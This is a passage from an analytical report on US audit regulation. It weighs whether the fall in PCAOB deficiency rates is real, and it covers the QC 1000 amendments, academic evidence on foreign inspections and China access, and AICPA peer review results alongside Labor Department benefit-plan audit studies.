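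The firms say that their audits improved. EY attributes its best-ever result to a $1 billion investment in technology and people, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. EY naturally wants to credit the money and has not shown that the investment caused the improvement, but the timing supports its claim. EY signed many of these opinions in early 2025, when the PCAOB was still fining firms regularly and the board's future was not yet in much doubt, so the firm's auditors had good reason to be careful. By 25 September 2025, more than four months before the new chairman took office, the board's acting chair, George Botic, could say with certainty that he expected the large firms' rates to fall again, as Ho reported. Rates also fell at small firms with little political influence, and political favours could not explain that. A rate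 this low has a precedent in 2020, when Deloitte had two deficient audits out of 53.

A commentator who suspects interference thinks the improvement is too large to be entirely real. He extends the trend from 2022 and gets a Big Four rate of 17 percent for 2025, or 14 percent if he starts from 2023. Those rates imply 36 to 44 deficient audits, and the PCAOB published 20. If he is right, 16 to 24 findings are missing from the published reports, either because inspectors overlooked them or because somebody removed them later. But a trend based on two or three years is a weak guide, and a straight line through all the rates from 2020 to 2024 forecasts 28 percent.

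The commentator also points to the uneven dates on the four reports and to the PCAOB's failure to explain the fall. In March 2025 the PCAOB published a staff study alongside that year's reports, but it published none with the reports of August 2026. The staff report that followed in October gave the rates, and the chairman said the PCAOB was still working out what had produced them. The commentator admits he is speculating, but he thinks it even more speculative to attribute the whole fall to simultaneous improvements at four firms.

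Enforcement slowed in 2025. The PCAOB concluded 28 auditing cases that year before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Of the $17.6 million in penalties, $17.3 million came under Williams. Enforcement staff and inspectors do different jobs, and a slowdown under an acting chair is unsurprising, but inspectors almost certainly noticed the change. They did much of their 2025 work after the House of Representatives had voted to abolish the PCAOB. Botic's September statement doesn't show whether this affected them, because cautious inspectors would also have produced low preliminary figures.

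Auditors who regard many findings as trivial have another explanation for the fall, which is that the earlier rates were too high. The Center for Audit Quality points out that the number of inspected audits followed by a restatement has recently been in single digits each year. If inspectors used to report minor errors and have stopped, the published rate would fall even if nobody audited any differently. But the 2025 report on EY still includes Issuer B's audit because of one poorly tested control, which inspectors who had stopped reporting minor errors would probably have left out. The disagreement is also partly about which findings should count, because investors might see leniency in a change that firms describe as dropping trivial findings.

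In Canada, CPAB (2026) found significant problems in 34 percent of the files it inspected in 2023, 24 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found a small increase in problems in 2025. These regulators mostly inspect different member firms from the American ones, so their results cannot refute EY, but they suggest that the fall in American deficiency rates was not part of a worldwide improvement.

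Much of the fall is probably real, since rates fell at US firms of every size and the decline was visible before the board's leadership changed. But the evidence does not rule out softer inspections as a partial cause, and their effect on a single firm's rate, such as EY's, could be substantial.

### What would settle it

The draft reports are the best evidence of whether findings were removed. The commentator suggests that audit committees ask their auditors whether the draft differed from the final report, why, and whether the firm had appealed to the board or the SEC. He thinks a congressional committee could demand the drafts, along with records of how board members voted and whether former Big Four staff stayed out of decisions about their old firms. If the drafts match the final reports, his main suspicion is wrong.

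Matching drafts would not show that inspectors were as strict as before. To test that, the PCAOB could take files its inspectors graded in 2022 or 2023, remove the results, and have current inspectors who have not seen the files grade them again. If they found far fewer deficiencies, inspectors would have become less strict. An inspection takes about a week, so a test with 40 files would need about 40 team-weeks.

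The PCAOB could also publish a combined deficiency rate each year for the Big Four audits it picks at random. Twelve picks at each firm would give only 48 a year, but several years of data would show whether audits in general were improving. Restatements will also provide some evidence, but slowly and incompletely, because many misstatements never come to light. The PCAOB's own study of the causes will be much more convincing if it includes the drafts and a blind regrading than if it relies on the firms' accounts of their investments.

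### The vote to abolish the PCAOB and the new board

The PCAOB did face the political pressure that worries sceptics. Project 2025, a conservative policy plan for President Trump's second term, had recommended eliminating it. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and transferred its work to the SEC. The Senate removed the provision, and the PCAOB survived.

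The SEC then changed the PCAOB's leadership. Botic, a former head of PCAOB inspections, became acting chair when Williams left. In early 2026 the SEC installed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, as chair and chose Mark Calabria, Kyle Hauptman and Steven Laughton as new members, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Logothetis took office on 10 February, and Botic stayed on as the only member of the old board. EY's results improved more than any other Big Four firm's, so it matters whether Logothetis took part in decisions on EY's report, but the confidentiality rules may prevent the PCAOB from disclosing this.

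The PCAOB also cut its budget, from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026 (Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the smaller budget "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission" (Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*). The PCAOB planned to lose 47 staff during the year and end with 817, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*. In November the board approved a further cut, to $350 million for 2027, along with a five-year strategy (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would bring the total budget reduction to 12 percent in two years.

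In August the PCAOB also announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The PCAOB exists to protect investors, who have far less reason than audit firms to follow its work closely. Without the office, investors will find it harder to be heard, though an advisory group of investors still comments on the board's proposals.

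### What QC 1000 asks of a firm

The new board wants to build its inspections on *QC 1000*, a standard on firms' quality control systems that the old board adopted in 2024. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 and replaces rules that the PCAOB inherited from the AICPA. It requires any firm with audits to do under PCAOB standards to run a yearly cycle. The steps below follow an invented problem through that cycle.

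1. The firm sets an objective, for instance that its teams will get enough evidence for every important estimate.
2. It works out what could go wrong. A team that is short of time might accept management's word.
3. It chooses a response, such as training, or a rule that a specialist must read the work on difficult estimates.
4. It checks whether the response works. Suppose it examines 40 finished audits and finds six in which the team relied only on what managers said.
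5. It looks for the cause, fixes it, and finds out whether the fix worked. Perhaps the specialists were too busy to read the files.
6. It concludes once a year whether the system as a whole is working, and reports this to the PCAOB in confidence.

The older rules also required firms to have a quality control system and monitor it. The major change is the yearly conclusion, because it requires a firm's leaders to state in writing whether the system works. If they report that it does and inspectors then find half the firm's audits deficient, the leaders will have to explain the discrepancy.

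On 9 September 2026 the board unanimously amended the standard, before it had taken effect. The board wanted to reduce costs it thought unnecessary and bring the standard closer to the other quality control standards firms already follow. One amendment limits how far a firm must look for repeats of a problem. In the example, the firm must still find out whether other teams relied only on managers' word, because a team that did so may lack the evidence for its opinion. If the problem were a missing signature on a well-supported audit, the firm would no longer have to search for others. This saves work, but a common small fault can be an early sign of poor supervision.

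The PCAOB (2026) also lets a firm consider its other safeguards when deciding whether a failed one amounts to a deficiency in the system. A firm may choose the date of its yearly evaluation, and it has to keep the records for only five years instead of seven. Firms that do no work under PCAOB standards no longer have to design a system, which seems sensible because they have no use for one. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*) and did not change the December start date (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*).

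### The independent reviewer

The most disputed amendment removed a check on a firm's yearly conclusion about its own quality control system. The 2024 version required firms with more than 100 issuer clients to have at least one independent person evaluate the main judgements behind that conclusion. Audit firms and the US Chamber of Commerce objected that the board had not properly signalled the idea in its original proposal, and some firms also said they could not find qualified people. *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* (Ho, 2026) sets out the arguments.

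Logothetis mainly argued that the reviewer would not be independent. The firm would choose and pay the reviewer and decide whether to keep them, so the reviewer would have reason to avoid trouble. A real safeguard would need somebody else to control the appointment and the pay, which he thought would be hard to arrange in practice for private firms. He added that firms or audit committees could still seek an outside review if they thought it worth the cost.

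His criticism of the reviewer's incentives is fair, but it applies equally to auditors, whom companies choose and pay. Congress responded to that problem in 2002 by adding safeguards while keeping audits compulsory. KPMG's British and American firms also both had to bring in outsiders after their inspection scandals.

The investors who advise the PCAOB wanted to keep the reviewer. Jeffrey Mahoney of the Council of Institutional Investors argued for the group that a firm's view of its own system needs some independent challenge, especially now that private equity investors are buying into accounting firms. He also thought the PCAOB had exaggerated the cost, because it based its estimate on the pay of directors at the largest American companies and at British audit firms, and those directors have much wider duties than the reviewer's.

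Botic voted for the package but said he was disappointed by this part. The board had considered keeping the reviewer only for firms with more than 500 issuer clients, of which there are five. Botic doubted the cost would be significant for firms of that size, and he thought nobody could measure the costs and benefits well enough for the economic analysis to decide the matter. That alternative would have addressed the complaint about scarce candidates, since five firms need only a handful of people, but not Logothetis's point about who pays them.

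### Judging systems instead of files

In April 2026, Logothetis called modernising inspections the board's "No. 1 priority", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to find risky clients and accounts, and said this might let them inspect more audits. Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, describes the plan as a shift from examining individual files to examining firms' systems. Both descriptions could be right if inspectors open more files but spend less time on each, which they would probably have to do with a smaller staff.

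The PCAOB set up an Inspections Modernization Council in May 2026 to advise on the details of the redesign. Its members come from outside the PCAOB and know the capital markets and the inspection programme. In July and August it met to discuss how to use quality control findings in inspections, what technology to use, what the published reports should contain and how firms should fix problems. The PCAOB (2026) posted the staff's discussion papers but noted that the board had not adopted them, so the final design could differ.

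Inspectors who review one file at a time can correct only a small share of a firm's mistakes, whereas fixing its training or supervision would also improve the files they never inspect. At BF Borgers, the findings on quality control helped explain why the firm's audit files were deficient. Auditors who complain about paperwork may also prefer being held responsible for their firm's system to being held responsible for every missing memo. The Center for Audit Quality supports a stronger focus on systems.

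However, the old peer reviews also judged systems, and Deloitte's review passed Andersen. A system can look excellent in a firm's documents while partners override it for an important client, as Andersen's partners did for Enron. An inspector usually discovers such overrides by reading the audit itself. Inspectors who had relied on KPMG's account of its system in 2016 would have credited its quality controls with results that came from a leaked inspection list.

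If a firm's internal assessments guide which audits are inspected, its staff will also know roughly which ones inspectors will choose. They could give those audits special attention, as KPMG did using leaked inspection lists, or mark a troubled audit as safe. The PCAOB can limit both problems by continuing to pick some audits at random and by checking whether the audits the firm rates as low-risk are sound. At EY that would take more than 12 random picks a year.

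The shift could also leave the public knowing less. If inspectors raise more of their concerns as criticisms of systems, the 12-month secrecy rule will cover more of them, and investors will see fewer of those concerns unless Congress changes the law.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act still requires the PCAOB to review selected audits as well as the firm's system, but it can change how many audits it reviews and how it selects them. Either change would affect the deficiency rate. If the new method starts with the 2027 inspections, only the 2026 results will be comparable with those of 2025, and one more year may not be enough to show whether the fall was real.

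## What changed when foreign auditors were inspected

Recent deficiency rates cannot show whether inspection makes auditors do better work. The PCAOB inspects every American firm that regularly audits issuers, so there is no uninspected group to compare them with. Foreign auditors come closer to providing one. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act applies the same registration and inspection rules to foreign firms that audit US-listed companies, but inspectors cannot work in France or China if the government there objects, and for years some governments refused to allow inspections.

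### The countries that kept inspectors out

The PCAOB began inspecting foreign auditors in 2005. Skadden's *SEC Approves PCAOB Rule Establishing Framework for Determinations* (2021) lists the kinds of law that governments used to block it. Gatekeeper laws let an auditor send its work papers to the PCAOB only through the local regulator, and other laws protect personal data, state secrets, bank customers or commercial secrets. The PCAOB negotiated with one country at a time. Between January 2011 and November 2017 it announced 16 agreements with regulators that had previously shut it out, according to *The Valuation Impact of PCAOB International Inspections on U.S. Multinational Corporations*. Germany reached an agreement in 2012 and France in 2013.

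Governments sorted auditors into an inspected group and an uninspected one, mostly for reasons of secrecy and sovereignty that had little to do with how well any particular firm audited. Economists call this a natural experiment. Researchers can compare how the two groups changed after inspections began, a method called difference-in-differences.

Suppose that auditors in a country that admits inspectors warned 10 percent of struggling companies that they might fail, and that the figure rose to 16 percent after inspections started. Over the same years it rose from 9 to 11 percent in a country that refused. The estimated effect of inspection is the first rise minus the second:

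(16 − 10) − (11 − 9) = 4 percentage points

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both countries equally, such as a recession, but not the effect of a change that happened only in the first country. If that country also toughened its bankruptcy law, the result would include the law's effect. Inspections began on different dates in different countries, so it is unlikely that such changes repeatedly coincided with them.

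### Judging an audit without the file

Researchers usually cannot read audit files, so they rely on proxies, which are published figures that should change when audits improve. All the common proxies have weaknesses.

A going-concern warning means the auditor has substantial doubt that a company can survive the next year. Managers dislike these warnings because they frighten lenders, so an auditor who issues more of them may be resisting pressure from clients. But an auditor who is afraid of inspectors may also warn too often. To tell the difference, a researcher has to check how many of the warned companies later failed. A rise in reported material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a company's internal controls, is also ambiguous because it could mean more alert auditors or worse controls.

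Another proxy is meant to detect earnings management, in which managers shift profit between years to make results look better. It uses accruals, the part of profit that has not arrived as cash:

accruals = profit − cash from operations

abnormal accruals = accruals − the accruals expected for a company with this growth and this much equipment

A company with $12 million of profit and $7 million of cash from operations has accruals of $5 million. If a statistical model of similar companies predicts $3 million, the other $2 million is abnormal. The managers may have invented it, or the company may have made a lot of honest sales on credit in December. Averaging over thousands of companies reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct for a change in honest accruals that happened at the same time as the inspections.

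Restatements are firmer evidence, because the company has admitted that its accounts were wrong, but they are rare. Inspectors who find a bad audit may cause a restatement that year, while better audits prevent restatements later, so an early rise in restatements could be a sign that inspections are working.

Aobdia, who has worked with the PCAOB's confidential data, compared 15 academic proxies of audit quality with the faults that inspectors and the firms' internal reviewers had found in individual audits. Only a few of the proxies, including restatements, agreed well with both. Studies that rely on abnormal accruals alone therefore deserve less weight than studies that find the same result on several measures.

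### Foreign auditors before and after

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) is the study closest to the simple example above. It compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with similar companies whose auditors it could not. The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients showed less earnings management. The study found no observable difference between the two groups of auditors before the inspection regime began, which supports the method's assumption that they would have continued to behave alike without inspections.

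Nervous auditors could account for the extra warnings and the extra reports of weak controls, since an auditor can add both without changing the accounts. Nervousness is a weaker explanation for the fall in earnings management. The effect appeared both in countries that had their own audit regulator and in countries that did not, so the PCAOB was not just making up for the lack of a local regulator. However, countries that refuse American inspectors may differ from the others in ways that also affect accounting, and the comparison cannot adjust for all of these differences.

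Krishnan, Krishnan and Song (2017), in *PCAOB International Inspections and Audit Quality*, studied the first inspection of each foreign audit firm. They looked at changes around both the inspection year and the report date, because investors learn what the inspectors found only when the report comes out. Clients with shares listed in the United States had lower abnormal accruals after the inspection. Value relevance, meaning how closely share prices follow the accounting numbers, rose after the report came out. Investors seem to have trusted the numbers more once they could read that inspectors had checked the auditor.

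The PCAOB has no authority over a French firm's audit of a company that sells shares only in France, and its inspectors do not choose such files. If those audits improve too, the firm has changed how it works in general, and not just prepared the files that inspectors might read, as KPMG partners did in 2016 when they repaired audits on the leaked list. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied such clients in 55 countries in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*. They found that a firm's first inspection improved its audits of companies with no American listing, beyond any improvement from the threat of inspection alone. This spillover is probably the best foreign evidence for inspection.

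It is unsettled whether the threat of inspection affects auditors more than the inspection itself. *Audit Regulation and Debt Financing*, a study of how PCAOB oversight affects borrowing by companies not listed in the United States, found that the threat mattered more. The two studies could both be right, because one measured audit quality and the other measured loans. If the threat accounts for most of the effect, the PCAOB can inspect fewer audits as its budget shrinks and lose little, provided that firms still believe they could be next. But if firms learn mainly from being inspected, fewer inspections will mean worse audits.

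### Whether clients can borrow more

Better audits should make it easier for honest companies to raise money, because lenders and shareholders have less reason to suspect the accounts. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff 2019) tested this by studying non-US companies before and after their auditor received an inspection report with no deficiencies. Afterward, the companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4 percent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 percent of assets. For a company with $1 billion of assets, that is $14 million of new capital and $5 million of new investment.

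The effects were larger for companies that were short of finance, and in countries with no audit regulator or one that did not inspect. The effect on financing was also stronger in countries with little corruption and a strong rule of law. These results fit together reasonably well, because an inspection report adds most where nobody else checks auditors, but a lender who trusts the accounts still needs courts that will enforce the loan.

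The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (2015), Shroff's summary of an early draft, reported increases of 11.5 percent in long-term debt and 11 percent in investment. A later summary by MIT Sloan, his business school, used data from 35 countries for 2002 to 2014 and reported additional capital of 0.5 percent of assets and additional investment of 0.3 percent. The published estimate for capital is almost three times the MIT Sloan figure. Drafts often change as referees ask for different samples and controls, but these estimates vary too much to support a precise claim about what inspections are worth.

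The researchers also disagree about loan terms. A financial covenant is a condition in a loan based on the borrower's accounts, such as a promise to keep debt below three times yearly profit. Shroff found signs that inspections led lenders to use more covenants, and he thinks this is one way inspection helps companies borrow. *Audit Regulation and Debt Financing* found that access for inspectors led to fewer and looser covenants. A lender who trusts the accounts can base more conditions on them, or may feel less need for conditions. Covenants are a poor test of whether inspection helps, because either result could be taken as evidence that it does.

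### Evidence from American firms

Inspections also began to affect American companies at different times, depending on each company's auditor, when the PCAOB inspected that auditor and when the company's financial year ended. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) uses these differences to study how strongly share prices respond to unexpected profits. If a company reports $1 per share more than investors expected and its share price rises by $2, the response is 2. Investors will pay less for the extra dollar if they suspect it is not real, so the response should grow as accounts become more credible.

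The response grew after the inspection regime began, and share trading after companies filed their annual reports also increased. The staggered timing matters because the Sarbanes–Oxley Act changed much else at about the same time, including the rules on internal controls and on executives' personal responsibility for accounts, and a simple comparison of years before and after 2002 would have mixed these changes together. But the study measures what investors believed. They may have trusted accounts more because they had heard that a new regulator was checking auditors, whether or not audits had improved much.

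DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied what auditors did and give reasons why inspections might fail to improve audits. Inspectors do not choose audits at random, so fixing the faults they find may not fix the firm's typical faults. Clients may also dismiss auditors who fix their faults, because the repairs cost money, which raises fees, and stricter auditors give more adverse opinions on internal controls.

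The study covers the financial years 2010 to 2013, after the PCAOB had told its inspectors to concentrate on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls. DeFond and Lennox compared each firm with itself over time and with other firms in the same year. When inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions and charge higher fees. More of the adverse opinions went to companies whose accounts contained misstatements, which suggests that the companies deserved them and the firms were not just being cautious. The changes could also have happened without the inspections, because a firm that had an unusually lax year would get a bad report and then tend to return to normal anyway.

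Aobdia's 2018 study used the PCAOB's records on individual engagements, which few researchers have seen. After inspectors found a serious gap in an audit, the auditors put more effort into later audits of that client and into other audits by the same partner or office. Fung and colleagues found a similar spillover abroad. The extra effort could include more of the documentation auditors complain about, so it is weaker evidence of quality than a change in the accounts would be.

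### Do clients learn anything from the reports?

Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that audit firms did not noticeably lose business after a bad inspection report. They concluded that clients did not see the reports as a useful guide to audit quality, and that the public knew less about audit firms under the PCAOB than it had when peer reviewers published an opinion on each firm.

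Their reports came from the early years of the regime, which probably explains part of the result. DeFond and Lennox note that the PCAOB did not state how many audits it had examined at the large firms until its 2010 reports. Earlier readers could see that inspectors had found eight bad audits at a firm, but not whether they had looked at 10 or 80. Today's reports give the number, so companies could now react differently. But the 12-month rule still hides the criticisms most useful to a client, and BF Borgers kept its clients despite a terrible public report.

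Even well-informed clients would learn little from inspection reports that didn't separate good audit firms from bad ones. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, tested whether the reports do this, using abnormal accruals, restatements and going-concern warnings to measure audit quality. Among smaller firms, which the PCAOB inspects every three years, reports of serious deficiencies were associated with worse audits. The study found no clear link among the large firms, which the PCAOB inspects every year. The large firms may be too alike for the test to separate, or the measures may be too crude.

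Lennox and Pittman's result is compatible with Shroff's. A foreign investor may know almost nothing about a medium-sized auditor in another country, so a clean report from an American regulator gives them new information. An American company choosing among the Big Four has other information. Inspections can also improve audits even if no client reads the reports, because the firm has to answer to the inspectors.

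### China and the threat of delisting

The largest group of uninspected auditors was in mainland China and Hong Kong. In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) formally determined that it could not fully inspect or investigate firms there because of the Chinese authorities' position. Fifteen of these firms had signed audit reports for 191 public companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion. The authorities said they could give access to work papers only under a cooperative agreement, but the PCAOB complained that they kept taking positions that stopped such agreements from being completed or carried out. The PCAOB's acting chair said it had strong cooperation everywhere else in the world.

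The PCAOB could have revoked the Chinese firms' registrations, but it left them in place for more than a decade while it negotiated. Congress added pressure in December 2020 by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which penalized the firms' clients. If the PCAOB determined for three years in a row that it could not inspect an auditor because of a foreign government's position, the SEC had to ban trading in the shares of companies that used that auditor. Gary Gensler, then SEC chairman, said that roughly 200 China-based companies faced a ban, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Gains*. The threat was also awkward for the United States, because American investors held shares in those companies.

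In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Under the agreement, the PCAOB could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities (PCAOB, 2022). Its inspectors could see complete, unredacted work papers, keep what they needed, and interview anyone who had worked on the audits. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing whether China would comply.

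The PCAOB had picked two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong, and told neither them nor the Chinese authorities until the agreement was signed. It deliberately chose audits of types China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. It started with five audits, then added two, one at each firm, in which the firm had done part of the work for another auditor. It added an eighth after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day. In December 2022 the PCAOB decided that it had complete access and withdrew its earlier determination. According to an SEC statement on the website of CCH, a legal publisher, this reset the three-year clock, and the decision concerned access, not the quality of the audits.

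Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong, according to the PCAOB's first reports on firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, published in May 2023. The deficiencies at KPMG Huazhen included unsupported audit work on revenue (Compliance Week's *PCAOB finds ‘unacceptable’ deficiency rates in first China/Hong Kong inspections*).

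Seven deficient audits out of eight is 88 percent, but with so few audits the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 47 percent to nearly 100 percent. Even so, the result is unlikely to be bad luck. Of all the audits the PCAOB inspected that year, 40 percent were deficient, and at that rate the chance of seven or more deficient audits out of eight would be below 1 percent. Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair at the time, said the results matched other first inspections around the world. This pattern is weak evidence that auditors do worse work when nobody inspects them, because a firm new to PCAOB inspections may do decent work but fail to document it the way the inspectors expect, and these eight audits came from a group chosen for its sensitivity.

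The two firms audited 40 percent, by market share, of the US-listed companies with mainland or Hong Kong auditors, and the PCAOB expected to reach 99 percent by the end of 2023. Congress had also shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The agreement made it easier to punish bad auditors. In July 2025 the PCAOB revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm, and fined it and its only partner $75,000 over audit work for the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies (Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*). But access to registered firms doesn't cover everyone who does audit work. In December 2025 the PCAOB sanctioned an American firm for failures that included not supervising an unregistered firm in China.

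Some in Washington suspect that China may only appear to be keeping to the agreement. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, told senators that the PCAOB's new members would look into how anyone can know whether access is "robust" (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In 2022 the Chinese authorities handed over the documents and arranged the interviews, and the PCAOB reported that they had withheld nothing. But inspectors have trouble noticing what is missing from a file, as the forged KPMG papers in Britain showed. They can reduce the risk by interviewing junior staff and asking for papers that the file mentions but does not contain.

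Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman, spent four days in China in October 2026. He watched inspectors work in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a vice minister of finance in Beijing on 14 October, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The inspectors had worked in Hong Kong in 2022, so inspections on the mainland are a step forward. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side would not lower its inspection standards in China and that co-operation still depended on continued full access. If the PCAOB lost that access and reported the loss two years in a row, the trading ban would apply.

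## AICPA peer review and the audits of benefit plans

Most American audits fall outside the PCAOB's oversight. State licensing boards and the AICPA oversee the firms that audit private companies, charities, local governments and pension plans, and peer review still covers this work. Benefit plans alone accounted for 86,863 audits in 2020, about ten times the number of companies that pay the PCAOB's levy.

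### A review every three years

All 50 states require accountants who perform audits to take part in a peer review programme. About 17,700 firms belong to the AICPA's programme, according to its *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025), and each has a review every three years. About 800 people lead the roughly 6,700 reviews a year.

The firm chooses its own reviewer, an accountant from an unconnected firm, and pays the fee. A firm that performs audits has a system review, which covers its quality control system and a sample of its files, as the large firms' reviews of one another did. Some kinds of engagement, including audits of benefit plans and of organisations that spend federal grants, are "must-select", meaning the reviewer has to read at least one if the firm does any. A firm that does only lighter work, such as compiling accounts from a client's figures without testing them, has an engagement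 review, in which the reviewer reads a few finished jobs but does not assess the quality control system.

A peer review can end in a pass, a pass with deficiencies, or a fail. According to the AICPA, a pass in a system review is a clean opinion on the firm's quality control system, a pass with deficiencies is a clean opinion except for the faults described, and a fail means the system does not give reasonable assurance. In an engagement review, a firm fails if every engagement the reviewer read fell materially short of the standards, and passes with deficiencies if only some did.

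The grade isn't final until a panel accepts the report. The AICPA has approved 24 organisations to run the programme, most of them state accountants' societies, and at each one a technical reviewer goes through the papers before the panel decides. The panel can also order corrective actions, and the review stays open until the firm has completed them. More than half of the 3,325 follow-up actions in 2024 were training courses. Others were stricter, such as having an outsider read the firm's work before it goes to the client. A firm that gets three poor grades in a row, which normally takes at least six years, is supposed to be referred for not co-operating, and that can lead to expulsion.

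### How many firms pass

These were the grades that the panels accepted in 2024.

| Grade | System reviews | Engagement reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2,430 (82.9%) | 2,932 (85.8%) |
| Pass with deficiencies | 339 (11.6%) | 331 (9.7%) |
| Fail | 162 (5.5%) | 155 (4.5%) |

So about one in six firms that perform audits gets less than a clean pass. Some firms fail, whereas none of the largest firms did when they reviewed one another before 2002. The rates vary by state. In New York in 2025, 151 of the 188 system reviews run by the main administering body ended in a pass (80 percent) and 23 in a fail (12 percent), according to a draft report in the New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026). In Virginia, 56 of 61 firms passed and one failed, according to the VSCPA, the state's accountants' society.

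The reviewers also record how many of the individual jobs they read were "nonconforming", meaning the work departed materially from professional standards. In 2024, 18 percent of audits were nonconforming, including 21 percent of benefit plan audits and 33 percent of the special audits of organisations that spend federal grants. These figures look worse than the pass rates and get much less publicity.

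### When the AICPA re-read the files

Since 2014 the AICPA has had specialists repeat part of the peer reviewers' work. A specialist reads the work papers for one must-select engagement that a peer reviewer has already reviewed, then compares conclusions. The AICPA notifies the reviewer and the firm only after the reviewer has submitted the review, so neither can take special care over that file. This is close to re-performance, and the PCAOB has no public equivalent.

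Some of these re-checks go to reviews that look risky and others to reviews that the AICPA picks at random. The random ones are the better guide. (The AICPA suspended the programme during the pandemic, and the 2024 round was about three-quarters complete when it published these results.)

| Year | Engagements re-read | Nonconforming, according to the specialist | Of those, caught by the peer reviewer |
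|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 85 | 47 | 26 (55%) |
| 2016 | 41 | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| 2017 | 54 | 21 | 13 (62%) |
| 2018 | 95 | 47 | 33 (70%) |
| 2019 | 77 | 44 | 35 (80%) |
| 2022 | 81 | 36 | 26 (72%) |
| 2023 | 62 | 23 | 12 (52%) |
| 2024 | 53 | 16 | 10 (63%) |

The AICPA concludes that its oversight and training have made reviewers better. The numbers support that up to 2019, but less so since then. Reviewers caught 48 of 86 bad engagements (56 percent) in the first three years of the table and 48 of 75 (64 percent) in the last three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement in the audits themselves is clearer, because the specialists found fault with 48 percent of the engagements in the early period and 38 percent in the later one.

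Even now, reviewers miss more than a third of the bad engagements that a specialist finds in the same files. Some of these misses will be honest disagreements, and must-select work is harder to judge than most, but the reviewers had the work papers, plenty of time and a mandate to examine them.

### What the Labor Department found

Employers' pension and health plans offer an unusual chance to check peer review from outside. Federal law requires almost every plan with more than 100 members to have its accounts audited. The Labor Department enforces that law and occasionally draws a random sample of plan audits, demands the work papers and grades them itself. Its five studies since 1989 found major deficiencies in 23, 19, 33, 39 and 30 percent of audits. A major deficiency means the auditor broke auditing standards badly enough to harm the audit's overall quality.

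The 39 percent comes from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Assessing the Quality of Employee Benefit Plan Audits* (2015), which covered 400 audits by 232 firms for plan years beginning in 2011. The margin of error puts the rate between 32 and 46 percent. The 30 percent comes from the department's *Audit Quality Study* (2023), which covered 307 audits by 222 firms for plan years beginning in 2020. Both studies weighted their results to represent all plan audits nationwide, and both found that the firms that audited the fewest plans did by far the worst.

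| Plan audits the firm does in a year | Major deficiencies, 2015 study | Major deficiencies, 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 76% | 70% |
| 3–5 | 68% | 51% |
| 6–24 | 67% | 50% |
| 25–99 | 42% | 38% |
| 100 or more | 12% | 17% |
| All | 39% | 30% |

The later figures for the smallest practices are rough because each is based on only about 20 audits, but the overall pattern is not in doubt.

Some of these audits skipped whole areas of work. In the U.S. Department of Labor's 2023 sample, one firm that audited only one or two plans had faults in 12 areas. It had done no work on benefit payments or on members' data, which would show, for example, whether the plan credited each worker with the right contributions. More typically, auditors failed to recalculate contributions or to check that employers had paid workers' money into the plan on time. Accountants who mostly audit ordinary businesses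 may not think of these tests, because an ordinary business has no equivalent.

Nearly all of the fall from 39 to 30 percent, which the Labor Department calls statistically significant, came from plans ending up with more experienced auditors. Firms with 100 or more plan audits did 42 percent of all plan audits in 2011 and 55 percent in 2020, while the number of firms doing only one or two fell by more than half. If each size of firm had kept its 2011 record, this shift alone would have brought the overall figure down to about 31 percent. Within the size groups, gains among the smaller practices roughly cancelled out a worse result among the largest, though that worse result may be due to chance.

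The deficient audits did become less flawed. The share with faults in five or more areas fell from 48 percent in the earlier study to 8 percent in the later one.

### Why a pass rate is not an audit failure rate

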